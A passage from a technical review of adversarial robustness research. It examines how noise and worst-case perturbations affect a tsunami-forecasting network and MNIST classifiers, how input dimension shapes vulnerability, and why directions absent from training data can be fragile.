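A real receiver is much more likely to produce noise than a perturbation that maximises the error. Rim and colleagues therefore generated Brownian noise, which drifts like a random walk, for each station series. In their example, noise of relative size 5% changed the forecast by 24%. They call this an adversarial example, but its amplification of 4.8 is far below the factor of 20 in their definition of an instability. The noise is also ten times as large as the PGD perturbation.

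Removing the noise's components along the LRHE directions reduced the forecast change by a factor of eight, to 3%, although the figure caption gives a factor of ten.

They then drew 1,000 samples of each of three types of noise, all scaled to about 5% of the record's norm. White noise, which is independent from one second to the next, had little effect. Brownian noise and what the paper calls power-law noise had a much larger effect, with amplification of up to five or six. The "power-law" noise actually has a Gaussian spectrum, proportional to exp(−k²/10) at frequency k, so nearly all its power is at the lowest frequencies. Filtering usually made the forecast changes much smaller.

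The Brownian result is stronger evidence than the PGD split in one respect, because removing 16 directions can hardly shorten the noise. The largest principal component of a random walk accounts for about 81% of its variance. The tsunami input has 180 series (60 × 3), so if the noise is independent and equally strong in all of them, the largest component of each series accounts for about 0.45% of the total variance. Any fixed set of 16 directions therefore contains at most about 7% of the noise's squared length, on average. Filtering would reduce noise of size 5% to no less than about 4.8%, yet in the example the forecast change fell from 24% to 3%. The noise shrinks too little to explain that fall, so most of the forecast change in that example must have come from the noise's components along those 16 directions.

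This noise did not come from a search for ways to exploit the network, either. The example therefore supports the claim that ordinary slow drift can excite the same sensitive directions as an attack. How often this happens on other records and in the other 24 networks is unknown.

### Why a warning centre cannot apply the same filter

In all these experiments, Rim and colleagues knew the perturbation because they had added it themselves. They filtered it and added what remained to the clean record. A warning centre, however, receives only the sum of the earthquake signal and the error.

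Suppose the clean record has a component of 3 along one LRHE direction and noise adds 0.05. The centre measures 3.05. The experimenters' filter would subtract 0.05 and leave the earthquake signal intact. If the centre applies the same projection to the whole record, it subtracts 3.05 and deletes the signal too. To subtract only the noise, it would need to know the clean component.

That deletion could do more harm than the noise. If 10% of a record's length lies inside the subspace, removing it changes the input by 10%, which is 20 times the size of the PGD perturbation. The forecast may also be most sensitive to changes in those directions.

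The expansion guarantees that most records have some signal along ψ₁. If we leave out the constant terms, the inner product of a record x with ψ₁ is v₁ᵀW₁x, the component of the first layer's values along v₁. This equals minus the length of the negative part of those values, so it is zero only if none of them are negative. For any other record, the filter removes part of the input.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that image classifiers are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to tell classes apart. If the tsunami network behaves similarly, deleting its sensitive directions would also delete much of the information it uses to forecast.

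A centre could instead estimate the clean record, treat its difference from the observed record as the perturbation, and filter only that difference. This requires an assumption about what real earthquake records look like. If the estimate is wrong, the filter will remove genuine motion or leave part of the error in place. The centre would also have to compute the 16 directions from the observed record, whereas the experiments used the clean one.

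Rim and colleagues describe the filter only as a potential approach. Their results show which components of a known error degrade the network's predictions, but a working filter would still need a way to separate those components from the signal.

### Removing seven directions from attacks on digits

Johnson and Rim's MNIST network classifies 99.48% of clean test images correctly. Its LRHE subspace has seven dimensions, while the input space has 784, one per pixel. Johnson and Rim ran AutoAttack with a relative perturbation size of 0.1, removed each perturbation's components in the subspace computed for that image, and checked whether the network still misclassified the image.

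AutoAttack alone succeeded on 28.01% of the images. When Johnson and Rim removed the seven LRHE directions, its success rate fell to 9.20%. As a control, they removed seven random directions in each of five trials, and the median success rate was 25.42% (range 25.34% to 25.45%). Removing the LRHE directions therefore undid about two thirds of the successful attacks, while removing random ones undid about a tenth.

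This comparison covers the whole test set, so it doesn't depend on a favourable example. But unlike the tsunami test, it doesn't separate the direction of a perturbation from its size. Johnson and Rim clipped the remaining perturbation and did not scale it back up to 0.1. (As printed, their formula clips the perturbation itself to the range from 0 to 1, which would delete every change that lowers a pixel value. They presumably clipped the perturbed image.)

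The loss of length alone could explain the entire fall in the success rate if about half the squared length of a typical perturbation lay in the seven directions. Losing that half would shrink a perturbation from a relative size of 0.1 to about 0.07. AutoAttack succeeded on 11.08% of images at a size of 0.075 and on about 4% at 0.05, so a success rate of 9.20% also corresponds to a size of roughly 0.07.

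Even that would be striking, because seven random directions would contain only 0.9% of the squared length on average. It would show that the attack's perturbations are concentrated in the LRHE subspace, but not that perturbations of equal length in the other 777 directions are any less dangerous. Johnson and Rim could distinguish the two explanations by reporting the share of length removed and repeating the test with rescaling.

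The random control also suggests that many of AutoAttack's examples lie just across the decision boundary, where a very small change can restore the correct answer. Removing 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length shortens it by less than half a percent, but doing so undid about one successful attack in eleven.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. A random direction in pixel space looks like white noise, whereas Johnson and Rim describe adversarial digits found with PGD as looking like smudged pencil. Seven smooth random patterns would be a fairer baseline, since they could overlap with a smudge without using any information about the network.

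About a third of AutoAttack's successful perturbations still changed the answer after all seven directions were removed, which left them with no component in the subspace before clipping. Johnson and Rim's description of the subspace as "the one in which adversarial perturbations lie" is therefore too strong. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that much of the perturbation lies there.

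### Stepping along the seven directions

Johnson and Rim also used the LRHE directions to construct attacks. For each image, they stepped forwards and backwards along each of the seven directions, using six step lengths from 0.05 to 0.3 of the image's norm, for a total of 84 attempts. They report that at least one attempt changed a correct answer on 7.79% of images. With random vectors instead of the LRHE directions, the median over five trials was 1.88%.

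The LRHE steps were therefore about four times as successful as random ones, but the longest were three times the size that AutoAttack was allowed. The paper gives a separate loss of accuracy for each step length:

| Relative step length | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 0.30 | 3.03 |

These losses add up to exactly 7.79, which suggests that Johnson and Rim counted each image once, at the shortest step that worked. If they counted some images at several lengths, the total is too high. Either way, steps within AutoAttack's limit of 0.1 account for at most 1.08 points, compared with 28.01 for AutoAttack. With a limit of 0.15, AutoAttack succeeded on 81.94% of images.

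Single LRHE directions are therefore weak attacks on this network, even though removing all seven defeats most strong attacks. This is possible because a strong attack can use the correct label and combine several directions in proportions suited to the image. A search over all combinations of the seven directions would show how much damage attacks within the subspace can do, but Johnson and Rim report only steps along single directions. The 34% result on the tsunami network partly fills this gap, since the projected PGD perturbation is a combination of directions in that network's subspace.

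### How surprising is it that a few directions matter?

For small perturbations, the algebra of the Jacobian already implies that a few directions matter, whichever method one uses to find them. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, set out the argument for classifiers. A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the highest. If the network is close to linear near the input, the smallest perturbation that lets a rival class catch up is

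δ = m·w / ‖w‖²

where m is the correct class's lead and w is the rival's row of the Jacobian minus the correct class's row. This perturbation lies in the span of the Jacobian's rows, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. Each step of a gradient-based attack such as PGD also lies in the span of the rows at the current point, at least before any clipping.

MNIST has ten classes, so the span has at most ten dimensions. Nine are enough, because only differences between scores affect the answer. Removing those nine directions from a perturbation would eliminate its effect as long as the network stayed linear. They would be a much more demanding comparison for LRHE than a random subspace, and finding them takes only ten backward passes per image.

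The bound is weaker for the tsunami network, whose Jacobian has 768 rows. But *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) shows that, for another kind of forecasting network, the worst perturbation of a given length lies along one direction, the one with the largest singular value. To first order, the same is true of the tsunami network near any one record.

So it isn't surprising that a small subspace can contain most of a worst-case perturbation. More notably, the LRHE calculation found subspaces that overlap strongly with the harmful perturbations on two different networks, even though it uses no input gradients. The algebra does not guarantee this overlap, since the LRHE directions can miss the sensitive ones entirely, as they did in the three-input ReLU example. Rim and colleagues could measure the overlap directly by computing the angle between the leading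 singular direction of the tsunami network's Jacobian and the 16-dimensional subspace.

Even a strong overlap would not make the remaining directions safe. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. An attacker who can't use the most sensitive directions may still succeed with others, though usually with a larger perturbation.

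The two studies are good evidence that LRHE finds a large part of the harmful subspace on these networks. The tsunami study controls for perturbation size but has few examples, while the MNIST study has many examples and a random control but doesn't control for size. Neither study searched for new attacks restricted to directions outside the subspace, so their results there, 8% and 9.20%, don't set an upper limit on the possible damage.

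Rim is an author of both papers, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Johnson and Rim do not claim that their findings extend to higher-resolution data. The code for both studies is public, so another group could add the missing search without rebuilding either experiment.

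## How input dimension changes the effect of random, structured and worst-case perturbations

White noise with a relative size of 5% had little effect on the tsunami forecast, but a PGD perturbation a tenth as large changed it by 36%. The number of dimensions can explain much of this difference.

### White noise

If a random perturbation has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared coordinates along D perpendicular axes add up to 1. Each squared coordinate has the same expected value, 1/D, because all directions are equally likely. If the first k axes span the sensitivity subspace, the part of the perturbation inside it has expected squared length k/D and length about √(k/D).

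With D = 92,160, this is 0.3% of the perturbation's length for one direction, 1.3% for 16 and 7.5% for 512. Individual draws vary less as k grows. The standard deviation of the squared length falls from about 35% of its mean for 16 directions to about 6% for 512.

The formula treats all k directions as equally sensitive. The Jacobian's singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, in decreasing order, give a version without this assumption. A small white-noise perturbation of length r changes the output by about

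r · √((s₁² + s₂² + …) / D)

while the worst perturbation of the same length changes it by r·s₁. The worst case is therefore √(D/k) times as harmful, where k now stands for (s₁² + s₂² + …)/s₁², a quantity called the stable rank. It is 1 if one direction dominates and 768 if all 768 singular values of the tsunami network are equal. Near any one record, white noise is thus between 11 and 304 times less harmful than the worst perturbation of its size. The PGD perturbation had an amplification of 72. If that was the worst possible, the amplification of white noise lies between 0.24 and 6.6.

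### Noise with a pattern

Real noise favours some directions. Let S be the covariance matrix of a zero-mean noise vector n, and let P be the matrix that projects onto the sensitivity subspace. The squared length inside the subspace is nᵀPn, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Pnnᵀ. Averaging over the noise turns nnᵀ into S, so

expected squared length in the subspace = trace(PS)

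The total expected squared length is trace(S). For white noise, S is a multiple of the identity and the ratio of the two is k/D, as before. For small perturbations, replacing P with JᵀJ gives the mean squared change in the output.

Suppose the network is sensitive only to a slow drift in one component at one station, shaped like a random walk's largest principal component. White noise puts 1/92,160 of its squared length in that direction. Brownian noise that is independent and equally strong in all 180 series puts about 0.45% there, as in the earlier filtering example, so it extends about 20 times as far in that direction as white noise of the same total length. If the same drift affected all 180 series, and the network was sensitive to that shared pattern, the ratio would be about 270.

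Smooth noise can also be less harmful than white noise. Brownian noise, which is a random walk, has very little power in patterns that alternate from one second to the next, so it would hardly disturb a network sensitive only to such patterns. It affected the tsunami network much more than white noise did, which suggests that the network's sensitive directions are smooth.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a one-direction version for classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to a flat decision boundary, and scale the noise so that trace(S) = 1. For the single direction w, trace(PS) is wᵀSw. To change the answer with a given probability, the noise must be about 1/√(wᵀSw) times as large as the worst-case perturbation. For a 15% chance of a changed answer, the true factor is between about half and twice this value.

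Franceschi and colleagues tested the theorem on VGG-19 with 30,000 photographs, adding noise only to nearly white pixels. If w points in a typical direction, the factor should be about √D however the noise is spread over the pixels. Most measurements fell between half and twice √D, but some images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than that. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so w is not random with respect to them. If the network makes little use of the background, trace(PS) is small for noise added there, and the noise does less harm.

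### The worst perturbation in a random subspace

An attacker may control only some of the input directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space, which they call semi-random noise. For a flat boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation about √(D/m) times as long as the unrestricted worst case. Godfrey and colleagues later observed the same square-root rule. In both cases it holds because only the gradient's projection onto the subspace matters.

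When m = 1, the subspace is a single random line and the factor is √D, or 304 for the tsunami network. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the worst case. The estimate is reliable for large m but rough for m = 1, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

Real decision boundaries are curved. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls that touch the boundary at one point, on either side of it. Let R be the radius of the largest such ball at the most sharply curved point, and r the worst-case distance to the boundary. Their theorem requires r/R to be at most about 0.2·m/D, and the limit is even lower when m is small.

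The factor m/D comes from the curvature of the boundary. A perturbation within the subspace must have length about r√(D/m) to reach the boundary. Over a distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from a flat one by about t²/(2R), which is r²D/(2mR) when t = r√(D/m). This deviation is small compared with r only if r/R is small compared with m/D. With m = 16 and D = 92,160, R must be at least 29,000 times r, but with m = 922, 500 times r is enough. The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

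Because R is difficult to estimate numerically in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat away from the corners. They also measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four networks, using subspaces with between 1/4 and 1/100 of the input dimensions. On average, it was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(D/m). This is close agreement, but 16 out of 92,160 dimensions is 1/5,760, far outside the tested range.

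The perturbation can also be meaningful to a human. Fawzi and colleagues built the subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", giving it 1/228 as many dimensions as the input. They found a combination of these words that was too faint to see but still changed the classifier's answer.

Basing a warning on a tsunami forecast introduces a decision boundary, which the forecast alone does not have. If a centre issues a warning whenever the forecast at gauge 901 exceeds one metre at a given time, the boundary consists of the records for which that forecast is exactly one metre. The theorem applies if this boundary is flat enough.

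### Limits on each input number

The factors above use Euclidean length, but many studies instead allow each input number to change by at most e. The longest perturbation within that limit changes every number by e, so its Euclidean length is e√D, or about 304e here. For example, a limit of five millimetres per number allows a Euclidean length of about 1.5 metres.

Raw dimension can therefore change what a test measures. If the stations reported twice a second, D would double. A fixed limit on each number would allow a perturbation √2 times as long, but the record's norm would also grow by about √2, so the relative size would stay about the same. A fixed Euclidean limit in metres would allow a smaller relative perturbation. Two studies with the same Euclidean limit but different values of D therefore test different relative levels of disturbance.

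The factor of 304 is only an upper bound on the extra harm. If each input number can change by at most e, the worst perturbation moves each one up or down by e, whichever raises the output. The output then changes by e times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the network uses only one input number, this sum equals the gradient's Euclidean length, and D has no effect. If it uses all the numbers equally, the sum is 304 times the Euclidean length. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a gradient in a random direction, the ratio of the sum to the Euclidean length approaches 0.8√D.

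Rounding errors are also limited for each input value, but they aren't aligned with the gradient, so a network can tolerate much larger rounding errors than worst-case perturbations. Franceschi and colleagues used this to predict how coarsely an image's pixel values can be rounded without changing the network's classification. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 photographs, and VGG-19's classification stayed the same for most of them with only three bits (eight levels) per pixel value.

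### Does a larger input make a network more fragile?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that networks become more vulnerable to worst-case perturbations as input dimension grows, because of the weights with which they start training. In a unit that adds up D inputs with random weights, standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of 1/√D. This keeps the output at a steady size because the positive and negative terms of an ordinary input largely cancel. But a perturbation of ±e per input can match the sign of every weight, so that all D terms add up and the output changes by about e · D · 1/√D, or e√D.

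They prove the same growth for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with many layers. The Euclidean length of the output's gradient does not grow with D. The √D factor comes from converting between norms, so it appears when we fix the perturbation's maximum change per input number or its size relative to the input, and disappears when we fix its Euclidean length.

To test the claim on trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. This raises D from 3,072 to as many as 196,608 but adds no information, so the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the data subspace stay the same. The sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to √D. Vulnerability rose with it, but accuracy did not change.

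The growth is avoidable in this experiment. A network that first averaged the copies of each pixel would divide each weight among them, leaving the sum of absolute values unchanged. With enough training on PGD examples, vulnerability also no longer depended on D, although accuracy started to fall at about the same point.

Others attribute the rise in vulnerability to the data. Gilmer and colleagues, and later Shafahi and colleagues, derived it from assumptions that amount to data spreading evenly over many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not behave like this, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The same objection applies to ground motion, because sampling it faster mostly adds values that are predictable from their neighbours.

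The initialisation argument is also incomplete, because its theorems assume independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on each other. The theorems do not cover max-pooling or leaky units, both of which the tsunami network has. Average pooling also reduces the gradients. For that network, √D growth is a hypothesis, which could be tested by retraining on records sampled every two or four seconds.

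A high raw dimension isn't necessary for instability either. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, construct classification problems with as few as two inputs for which every accurate ReLU network of a given size is unstable. Arbitrarily small changes to at most two input numbers produce errors, although a stable and accurate network of another size exists. However, the number of examples the theorem requires grows as the product of the layer widths raised to the power 3/2. For 16 hidden layers of 64 units, that is about 10⁴³ examples times a constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to a network trained on 613 earthquakes.

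Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew with √D. A sensitivity analysis based only on the 613 training events could therefore underestimate the network's response to errors in new records.

### Losing a station

When a station fails and its channels read zero, 3 × 512 = 1,536 input numbers change together. If all 60 stations recorded motion of similar strength, the perturbation's relative size is √(1/60), or 13%, which is 26 times that of the PGD perturbation. Losing a station close to the rupture would change the input even more.

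The change this fault makes to the input is the station's own signal with its sign reversed. The network uses that signal to make its forecast, so the white-noise formula doesn't describe the fault. The worst-case figure doesn't describe it either, because nobody has chosen the change to do the most harm. Multiplying 13% by the PGD amplification of 72 gives a forecast change of more than 900%, while white noise of that size would give about 12% if the network had 16 equally sensitive directions. These estimates are too far apart to be useful.

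Neither is needed, because each record has only 60 possible losses of one station and 1,770 of two, and an analyst can run the network on all of them. A working station also reads zero when the ground has not moved, so the input needs a separate flag to distinguish this from a lost station.

A station that sends wrong data can move the input along any combination of its 1,536 directions. If these directions formed a random subspace, the worst perturbation within it would have to be √60, or 7.7, times as long as the unrestricted worst case to have the same effect. For small perturbations, the true factor is no higher than this for at least one station, because the squared length of the worst-case direction is the sum of 60 contributions, one per station, and at least one of them must be 1/60 of the total or more. If a single station contributed a quarter, its factor would be at most 2.

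Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, compared the effects of missing sensors and noise on real recordings. The benchmark has 28,462 windows from Japan's Hi-net seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a Utah borehole and vibrating machinery. Each window has eight channels of 256 samples, and the task is to detect whether it contains an event. Kurosawa trained all four networks below with sensor dropout, which sets each channel to zero with probability 0.2. The score is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen window with an event above a randomly chosen window without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

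| Network | 4 of 8 channels lost (71%) | 7 of 8 channels lost (94%) | White noise (100%) | White noise (133%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON (Kurosawa's design) | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| Plain convolutional | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.93 | 0.572 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.82 | 0.532 |
| Small transformer | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.89 | 0.805 |

The percentages are relative perturbation sizes, assuming equally strong channels. Losing seven channels and adding white noise at 100% perturb the input by nearly the same amount, yet CEPHALON scored 0.586 with the channels missing and 0.970 with the noise. Of the four networks, the temporal convolutional network did best with missing channels and worst with noise. Perturbation size and raw input dimension were the same for every network, so they can't explain these differences.

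Kurosawa attributes CEPHALON's tolerance of noise mainly to sensor dropout. Removing it lowered the score at a noise size of 178% from 0.899 to 0.603. But the two convolutional networks were trained the same way and scored about 0.5 at that noise level, so dropout alone does not produce this tolerance. Two thirds of the windows come from machinery, and detecting an event is a much simpler task than forecasting a wave, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the tsunami network would perform if it lost a station.

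### Networks that pass random tests

Random perturbations are very unlikely to point in a sensitive direction, so a network can pass thousands of random tests and still have an adversarial example nearby. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this the paradox of apparent stability. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to two, five or ten times as long as the smallest successful attack they had found. The last three columns show how many of these images the network misclassified at least once.

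| Test images | Raw dimension | Vulnerable to attack | 2× length | 5× length | 10× length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues prove that, for an input near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the input dimension D. The component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of about 1/√D times the noise's length, and the largest of 2,000 draws is typically 3.4 standard deviations. Random noise should therefore start to cause errors when its length is about √D/3.4 times that of the smallest successful attack. This ratio is 8 for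 Fashion-MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 114 for ImageNet.

Random noise starts to cause failures at smaller lengths than the exponential formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation changed the answer on 40.6% of the vulnerable images. The attack may have missed the smallest perturbation, or the decision boundaries may curve towards the images. The data support the claim that random tests miss adversarial examples, but the formula overstates how robust networks are to large random noise.

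The effect also depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analysed a second model, in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as D grows, and found that random perturbations still reveal errors however large D is.

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, extended the flat-boundary result to deep networks. ReLU units divide the input space into regions with flat faces, and the classifier gives one answer throughout each region. No region has more faces than the network has units, n. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest face. Random noise of length r crosses a given face with probability at most e^(−a²D/2r²), so adding up the faces gives

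probability that the answer stays the same ≥ 1 − n · e^(−a²D/2r²)

With D = 92,160 and a million units, this guarantees a failure rate below 1% for noise up to 50 times as long as a. With 100,000 units, the limit is 53 times, so the number of units hardly matters.

The guarantee is weak when a is small. A face marks any place where a unit switches on or off, although most such switches leave the network's answer unchanged. In a network with hundreds of thousands of units, some unit is probably very close to switching at almost any input, which makes a tiny and the guarantee useless at realistic noise levels. Kůrková also says that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, but this may be too cautious, since a convolution is a linear map with repeated weights and the proof doesn't seem to require the weights to differ.

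For the tsunami network, the same geometry implies that fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ random directions has 10% or more of its length along a given sensitive direction. Rim and colleagues' 1,000 white-noise samples therefore provide good evidence about white noise but almost none about attacks.

### Which dimension belongs in which calculation

| Question | Quantities needed | Tsunami network |
|---|---|---|
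| How much worse is the worst case than white noise? | D and the Jacobian's stable rank | 11 to 304 times |
| How much patterned noise reaches the sensitive directions? | trace(PS) and trace(S) | Needs a noise model |
| How long is the worst perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace? | D and m | 76 times the unrestricted worst case for m = 16 |
| What Euclidean length does a limit of e per number allow? | D | 304e |
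| What does losing one station do? | The record and the network | 60 runs per record |

The table includes neither the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, nor the dimension of the data subspace. Using either as k in √(k/D) assumes that the network responds equally to every direction in which the training data vary and to no others. If d were 20, for example, the formula would give 1.5% as the share of white noise in the sensitive directions, even if the network also responded to hundreds of directions in which the training data do not vary.

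## Why directions absent from the training data can be the most fragile

Training corrects only the errors a network makes on the training data. If the data never vary along some direction, those errors don't depend on how the network responds to changes in that direction, so a strong response can remain after training.

### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose two adjacent sensors give readings a and b. In every training event, both readings equal s, and the correct output is also s. A linear model computes w₁a + w₂b, which equals (w₁ + w₂)s on these events. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 100 and −99.

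Gradient descent repeatedly steps against the gradient of the error. For half the squared error, that gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)s² for both weights, so each step changes them equally and their difference stays the same. If they start at 0.9 and −0.7, training raises each by 0.4, to 1.3 and −0.3. Their sum is now 1, which is correct, but their difference is still 1.6.

If a reads 0.1 too high and b reads 0.1 too low, the output rises by 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16. A real rise of 0.1 at both sensors has the same Euclidean length but raises the output by only 0.1. The model is therefore 1.6 times as sensitive to a disagreement that never occurred in training as to the signal it learned. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement would have had no effect.

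Weight decay removes most of this sensitivity. It adds ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the error, so each step of size η also multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, 1,000 steps shrink the difference from 1.6 to about 0.01. Weight decay also introduces a small bias. If the mean square of s is 1, the sum settles at 0.98 instead of 1.

Adding noise during training has the same effect. For a linear model, independent noise of variance ν on each sensor adds ν(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error, which is equivalent to weight decay with λ = ν. Starting both weights at zero also works, because their difference then stays at zero.

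The tsunami network would have this problem on a large scale if its first layer were dense, meaning that every unit had its own weight for each input number. Each training step adds multiples of the training records to a unit's list of 92,160 weights. The 613 records span at most 613 directions, so without weight decay the weights' components along at least 91,547 directions would keep their initial values.

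That count doesn't apply to the real network, because its first layer is a convolution, which uses the same weights at every time step. If a filter covered three seconds, it would have 180 × 3 = 540 weights, and the 613 records would supply about 300,000 three-second windows to train them. Those windows may well vary in all 540 directions, but some of the variation will be very weak because the records are so redundant across stations and over time.

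### Data in a flat subspace

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the two-sensor argument to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network has D inputs and m hidden units, and it sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. The training data lie in a linear subspace that leaves out ℓ directions. Training updates only the first layer, whose weights start out random with variance 1/D, a standard choice.

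As with the two sensors, the weights along the ℓ missing directions never change. If k hidden units are active at an input, the part of the output's gradient along those directions has length at least

√(kℓ / (2mD))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For a dense network with the tsunami network's input size, and half its units active, this is about 0.5.

A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, since units may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perturbation within the missing directions reverses the sign of the output. Its length is at most

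8√2 · |output| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current answer. The perturbation follows the same line for every input, and only its length and sign vary. This makes it a universal perturbation, like those that Cui and colleagues computed from gradients.

The theorem's constants are loose. Suppose that input values are typically about 1, so a record has length 304, and that the output is 1. If a quarter of the units count towards k′, the theorem guarantees a perturbation of length 45, or 15% of the record's length. The gradient bound suggests that a length of 2, or 0.7%, could be enough. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which limits this network to about 135 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe that condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

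Both remedies from the two-sensor example also apply here. Lowering the variance of the initial weights from 1/D to 1/(2D²) reduces the gradient along the missing directions to at most 1/√D, or 0.003 here. Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. In tests on a three-layer network trained on data that lay exactly in a subspace, smaller initial weights made the network more robust outside the subspace and had almost no effect on attacks within it.

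### Clusters near a low-dimensional surface

Real data rarely lie exactly in a flat subspace, so Haldar and colleagues assume instead that the data form k clusters, each with one of two labels. Each example is a d-dimensional signal placed in D dimensions by a distance-preserving linear map, plus a random offset and a little noise. The offset has variance τ² per coordinate and is the same for every example in a cluster. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

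Their network also has one hidden layer of ReLUs, but they train both layers and assume that training runs until it converges. An earlier theorem implies that the network then approaches a solution of the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In such a solution, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. The offsets are part of those inputs, so the network acquires weights along them even though they contain none of the original signal.

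The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other.
- Within a cluster, the signal strays from the centre by at most √2·ln d, and the noise has length at most 1.
- The offset variance τ² is at most of the order of d/D, but large enough for gτ² and dτ² to exceed thresholds that depend on k.

These conditions are much stricter than they look. With two clusters, gτ² must exceed about 2,900, but it is at most 100 in the paper's simulations. The constants in the appendix also require an intrinsic dimension in the millions. The theorem is best read as a claim about how vulnerability scales that needs support from the experiments.

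Let c be the share of clusters with the rarer label. An off-manifold perturbation that changes the answer then exists with Euclidean length at most of the order of

d / (c√(k·g·τ²))

and with a change to any one coordinate of at most the order of

d·√(2 log 2g) / (c·g·τ)

The effect of raw dimension depends on how τ² changes with D. If τ² = 1/D, each offset has length about 1, gτ² = g/D approaches 1, and the Euclidean bound levels off at d/(c√k). If τ² = d/D, each offset is about as long as a cluster centre, and the bound levels off at √d/(c√k). The per-coordinate bound goes to zero in both cases, roughly as √(log D / D). The table gives the values for d = 100, leaving out c, k and the unstated constants.

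| Offset variance τ² | Raw dimension D | Euclidean bound | Per-coordinate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/D | 1,000 | 105 | 13.6 |
| 1/D | 100,000 | 100 | 1.6 |
| d/D | 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| d/D | 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

A hundredfold increase in D lowers the Euclidean bound by only 5%. The fall in the per-coordinate bound comes almost entirely from the √D conversion described in the previous section.

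The corresponding Euclidean bound for an on-manifold perturbation, which stays within the directions of the signal, is about 7 in all four rows. The theorem therefore doesn't show that directions outside the data are the most fragile when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't determine which directions are more fragile.

### Are the initial weights to blame?

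Melamed and colleagues attribute the fragility to initial weights that training never corrects. Haldar and colleagues reply that this effect disappears with enough training. With the losses they consider, the trained weights keep growing while the uncorrected ones stay the same size, so the uncorrected weights eventually make no difference to the prediction. They accept that real training stops sooner and that initialisation still matters in practice, but they don't consider it the main cause.

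In simulations, starting from weights 100 times smaller made the network only slightly more robust, and so did weight decay. In the weight decay runs, λ and the step size were both 0.1 and training took 500 steps, which would have shrunk any initial weight that the loss gradient left unchanged to 0.7% of its starting value (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The network remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks, so leftover initial weights can't have been the main reason for its vulnerability.

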